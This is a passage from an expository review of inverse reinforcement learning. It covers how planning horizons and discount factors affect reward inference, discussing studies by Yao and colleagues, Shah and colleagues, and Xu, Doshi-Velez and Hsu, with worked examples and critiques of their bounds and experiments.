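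When the bias is known, however, it can be useful to the observer. The full title of *Human irrationality* calls irrationality "both bad and good for reward inference", and the delayed prize shows how it can be good. A player who doesn't discount at all will wait for a prize worth 100 however far away it is, so the observer learns only that the smaller prize is worth less than 100. But if a player has a discount factor of 0.9 and waits eight steps but not nine, an observer who knows that factor can conclude that the smaller prize is worth between 39 and 43.

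### Demonstrators who share a reward but not a horizon

One way to learn about both patience and utility is to watch several people who want the same thing but plan different distances ahead. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of doctors who take patients off ventilators. Some do it sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition. Yao and colleagues represent each horizon by a discount factor and try to infer these factors along with the shared reward.

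The smallest of their three test problems has an exit worth 10 and two possible stops on the way, worth 6 and 7. An attempt to go straight to the exit succeeds 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the first stop and 60 per cent for the second. A failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. With a discount factor below about 0.43, the agent does best to go straight to the exit. Between 0.43 and 0.88 it should head for the first stop, and above 0.88 for the second.

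Suppose an observer knows the exit is worth 10, assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and watches the least patient agent go straight to the exit. He will conclude that the first stop is worth less than about 0.5, although it is actually worth 6. If he also sees the other two agents, he has evidence that the stops are worth visiting for anyone willing to wait.

To find out how much the extra demonstrators help, Yao and colleagues assumed they knew each demonstrator's exact probability of taking each action, and tried every combination of discount factors at intervals of 0.01. With two demonstrators in the small problem, every pair of factors had a reward that explained both policies perfectly. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new versions of the task, with an error above 0.5 on the researchers' scale. With three demonstrators, only the true factors had a reward that fitted,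 and the same was true in the other two problems.

The result for three demonstrators is weaker in the small problem than it looks. Only the first choice matters in that problem, and it has three options, so each demonstrator supplies at most two independent probabilities. Three demonstrators supply at most six, but the observer has to infer seven unknowns, four rewards and three discount factors. Other combinations, with values between the grid points, probably fit too. The evidence from the other problems is stronger because choices matter in many more places. Yao and colleagues also concede that their practical algorithm accepts more solutions than the theory suggests, because it requires only an approximate match.

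Two algorithms infer rewards when the horizon is unknown, one for agents that always take the best action and one for agents that choose with some noise. A simple extension of an older method could give different demonstrators the same discount factor, so a requirement was added that the demonstrators remain distinguishable. In a small problem, the first algorithm estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which put the agents in the right order but didn't match their true values.

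The researchers then tested the learned rewards in 100 randomly altered versions of each problem.

| Problem | What the agents trade off | Average error, always take the best action | Average error, choose with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit with two stops | A likely reward against extra rewards that take longer | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| Two prizes in a grid | A nearby prize of 2 against a distant one of 20 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
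| Cliff | A prize of 20 against the risk of a fall on the way | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This approach works only if the demonstrators have the same reward. If one doctor takes patients off ventilators early because she worries more about infections, the algorithm will mistake her concern for impatience. It would make a similar mistake with the chocolate lover and the short-sighted player, who differ in how much they like chocolate as well as in how far they plan. Yao and colleagues leave cases where both rewards and planning horizons differ to future work. Watching one person in tasks of different lengths avoids this problem, as long as her tastes and way of planning stay the same.

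### Inferring preferences from a tidy room

Yao and colleagues' demonstrators reveal their whole policies, but a household robot might arrive after people have made all their choices. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed an algorithm for this situation in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their example, a robot enters a room where Alice has been living. It sees an unbroken vase where a careless person would probably have knocked it over, and infers that she wants it intact.

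The algorithm considers every path Alice could have taken that would leave the room in the state the robot finds it. For each possible reward, it adds up the probabilities of those paths, and it chooses the reward that makes the present state most probable. In the tests, the robot learned to avoid the vase and to pick apples after it saw two in a basket. It failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase.

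To do this calculation, the algorithm needs the number of steps Alice has been acting for. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, while someone who cares never breaks it. After ten steps, an unbroken vase is only 1.7 times as likely if Alice cares as if she doesn't. After 50 steps, it is 13 times as likely. If the algorithm overestimates the number of steps, it will therefore assign too high a probability to her caring.

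In the apple example, the same mistake has the opposite effect, because a robot that overestimates Alice's time will underestimate how much she likes apples. Picking two apples suggests that she wants them if she had only just enough time to pick two, but she seems much less keen if she had 100 steps.

The algorithm models Alice as planning over the same number of steps that she acts for. But a short-sighted Alice could act for 100 steps while planning only two ahead. If the trees are too far from the basket, she will never start to carry an apple across, because the reward lies beyond her planning horizon. The robot would find an empty basket and conclude that she doesn't want apples.

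### When a shorter horizon imitates better

Assuming the wrong horizon can also help. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied demonstrators that planned with a discount factor of 0.99. Algorithms that assumed a lower discount factor often copied the demonstrators better than algorithms that assumed the true one, especially when data were scarce.

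The delayed prize example suggests why. An algorithm given choices from only a few squares of a grid will probably put some rewards in the wrong places. Suppose it puts a reward of 10 in an empty square. At a discount factor of 0.99, that mistake adds about 9 to the value of going there from ten steps away, and could change the predicted route in much of the grid. At 0.5, it adds only about 0.01, so it affects little beyond the neighbouring squares. But an algorithm that assumes too low a factor also ignores distant rewards that the demonstrator is pursuing.

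Xu and colleagues express this as a limit on how much worse the copied policy can be than the demonstrator's. With high probability, the loss is at most

2R / (1 − g)² × √(ln(SM / 2δ) / 2N) + R(G − g) / ((1 − G)(1 − g))

Here G is the true discount factor, g is the assumed one, and R is the largest possible reward. S is the number of situations, M is the number of policies that could be optimal under g, and N is the number of choices observed. The limit fails with probability at most δ. The first term comes from errors in the inferred reward and grows as g rises. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor and disappears when g equals G. The limit may therefore be lowest when g is somewhere between 0 and G.

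The formula shows the trade-off but gives little information about its size. With 100 situations, 100 observed choices and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the limit is at least 99R, even if M is as small as 1. When G is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R anyway.

Part of the proof is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues argue that M rises from 1 when the discount factor g is 0 to a very large number as g approaches 1. But their definition lets the reward depend on the situation and the action. Any policy is therefore optimal under a reward of 1 for each action it chooses and 0 for every other action, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation. This works at every discount factor, including 0, so M doesn't grow. The argument could still apply to narrower sets of rewards, such as those that depend only on the situation.

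The experiments provide the better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two kinds of grid, each in an easier and a harder version, and generated ten random environments for each of the four tasks. In the first kind, the easier version had 100 squares and four goals, and the harder one had 225 squares and six goals. In the second kind, rewards depended on nearby objects. The researchers varied the number of observed choices, tried two standard algorithms and counted the squares where the copied policy took a different action from the demonstrator.

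Both algorithms made the fewest errors at a discount factor below 0.99, whatever the amount of data. The researchers also tested a way to choose the factor without knowing the true one. They drew 20 factors at random, fitted a reward to 80 per cent of the observed choices at each factor, and kept the factor that best predicted the other 20 per cent. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. With one of the algorithms, the chosen factor fell sharply at first as data increased, then gradually rose.

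All 20 candidates were below 0.99, so this procedure could not have chosen the true factor or a higher one. The comparison with an algorithm that used 0.99 is therefore more informative than the chosen values.

These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, because the score counts matching actions. Skalse and Abate distinguish inferring rewards to imitate someone from inferring them to find out what she wants. For imitation, the reward can be wrong as long as the actions are right. For example, the greedy explanation, which assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the player did, reproduces her behaviour perfectly but doesn't predict what she would do if someone closed her usual route or offered her a new prize.

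The findings make short-sightedness harder to diagnose. All the demonstrators in these experiments were patient, yet the discount factor that best predicted their choices was too low. An observer who estimated a planning horizon this way could mistake a patient person for a short-sighted one simply because he had seen too few of her choices. He could check by running the same procedure on the same number of choices from a simulated patient planner. If the fitted factor is just as low for the simulated planner, it is no evidence that the person is short-sighted.
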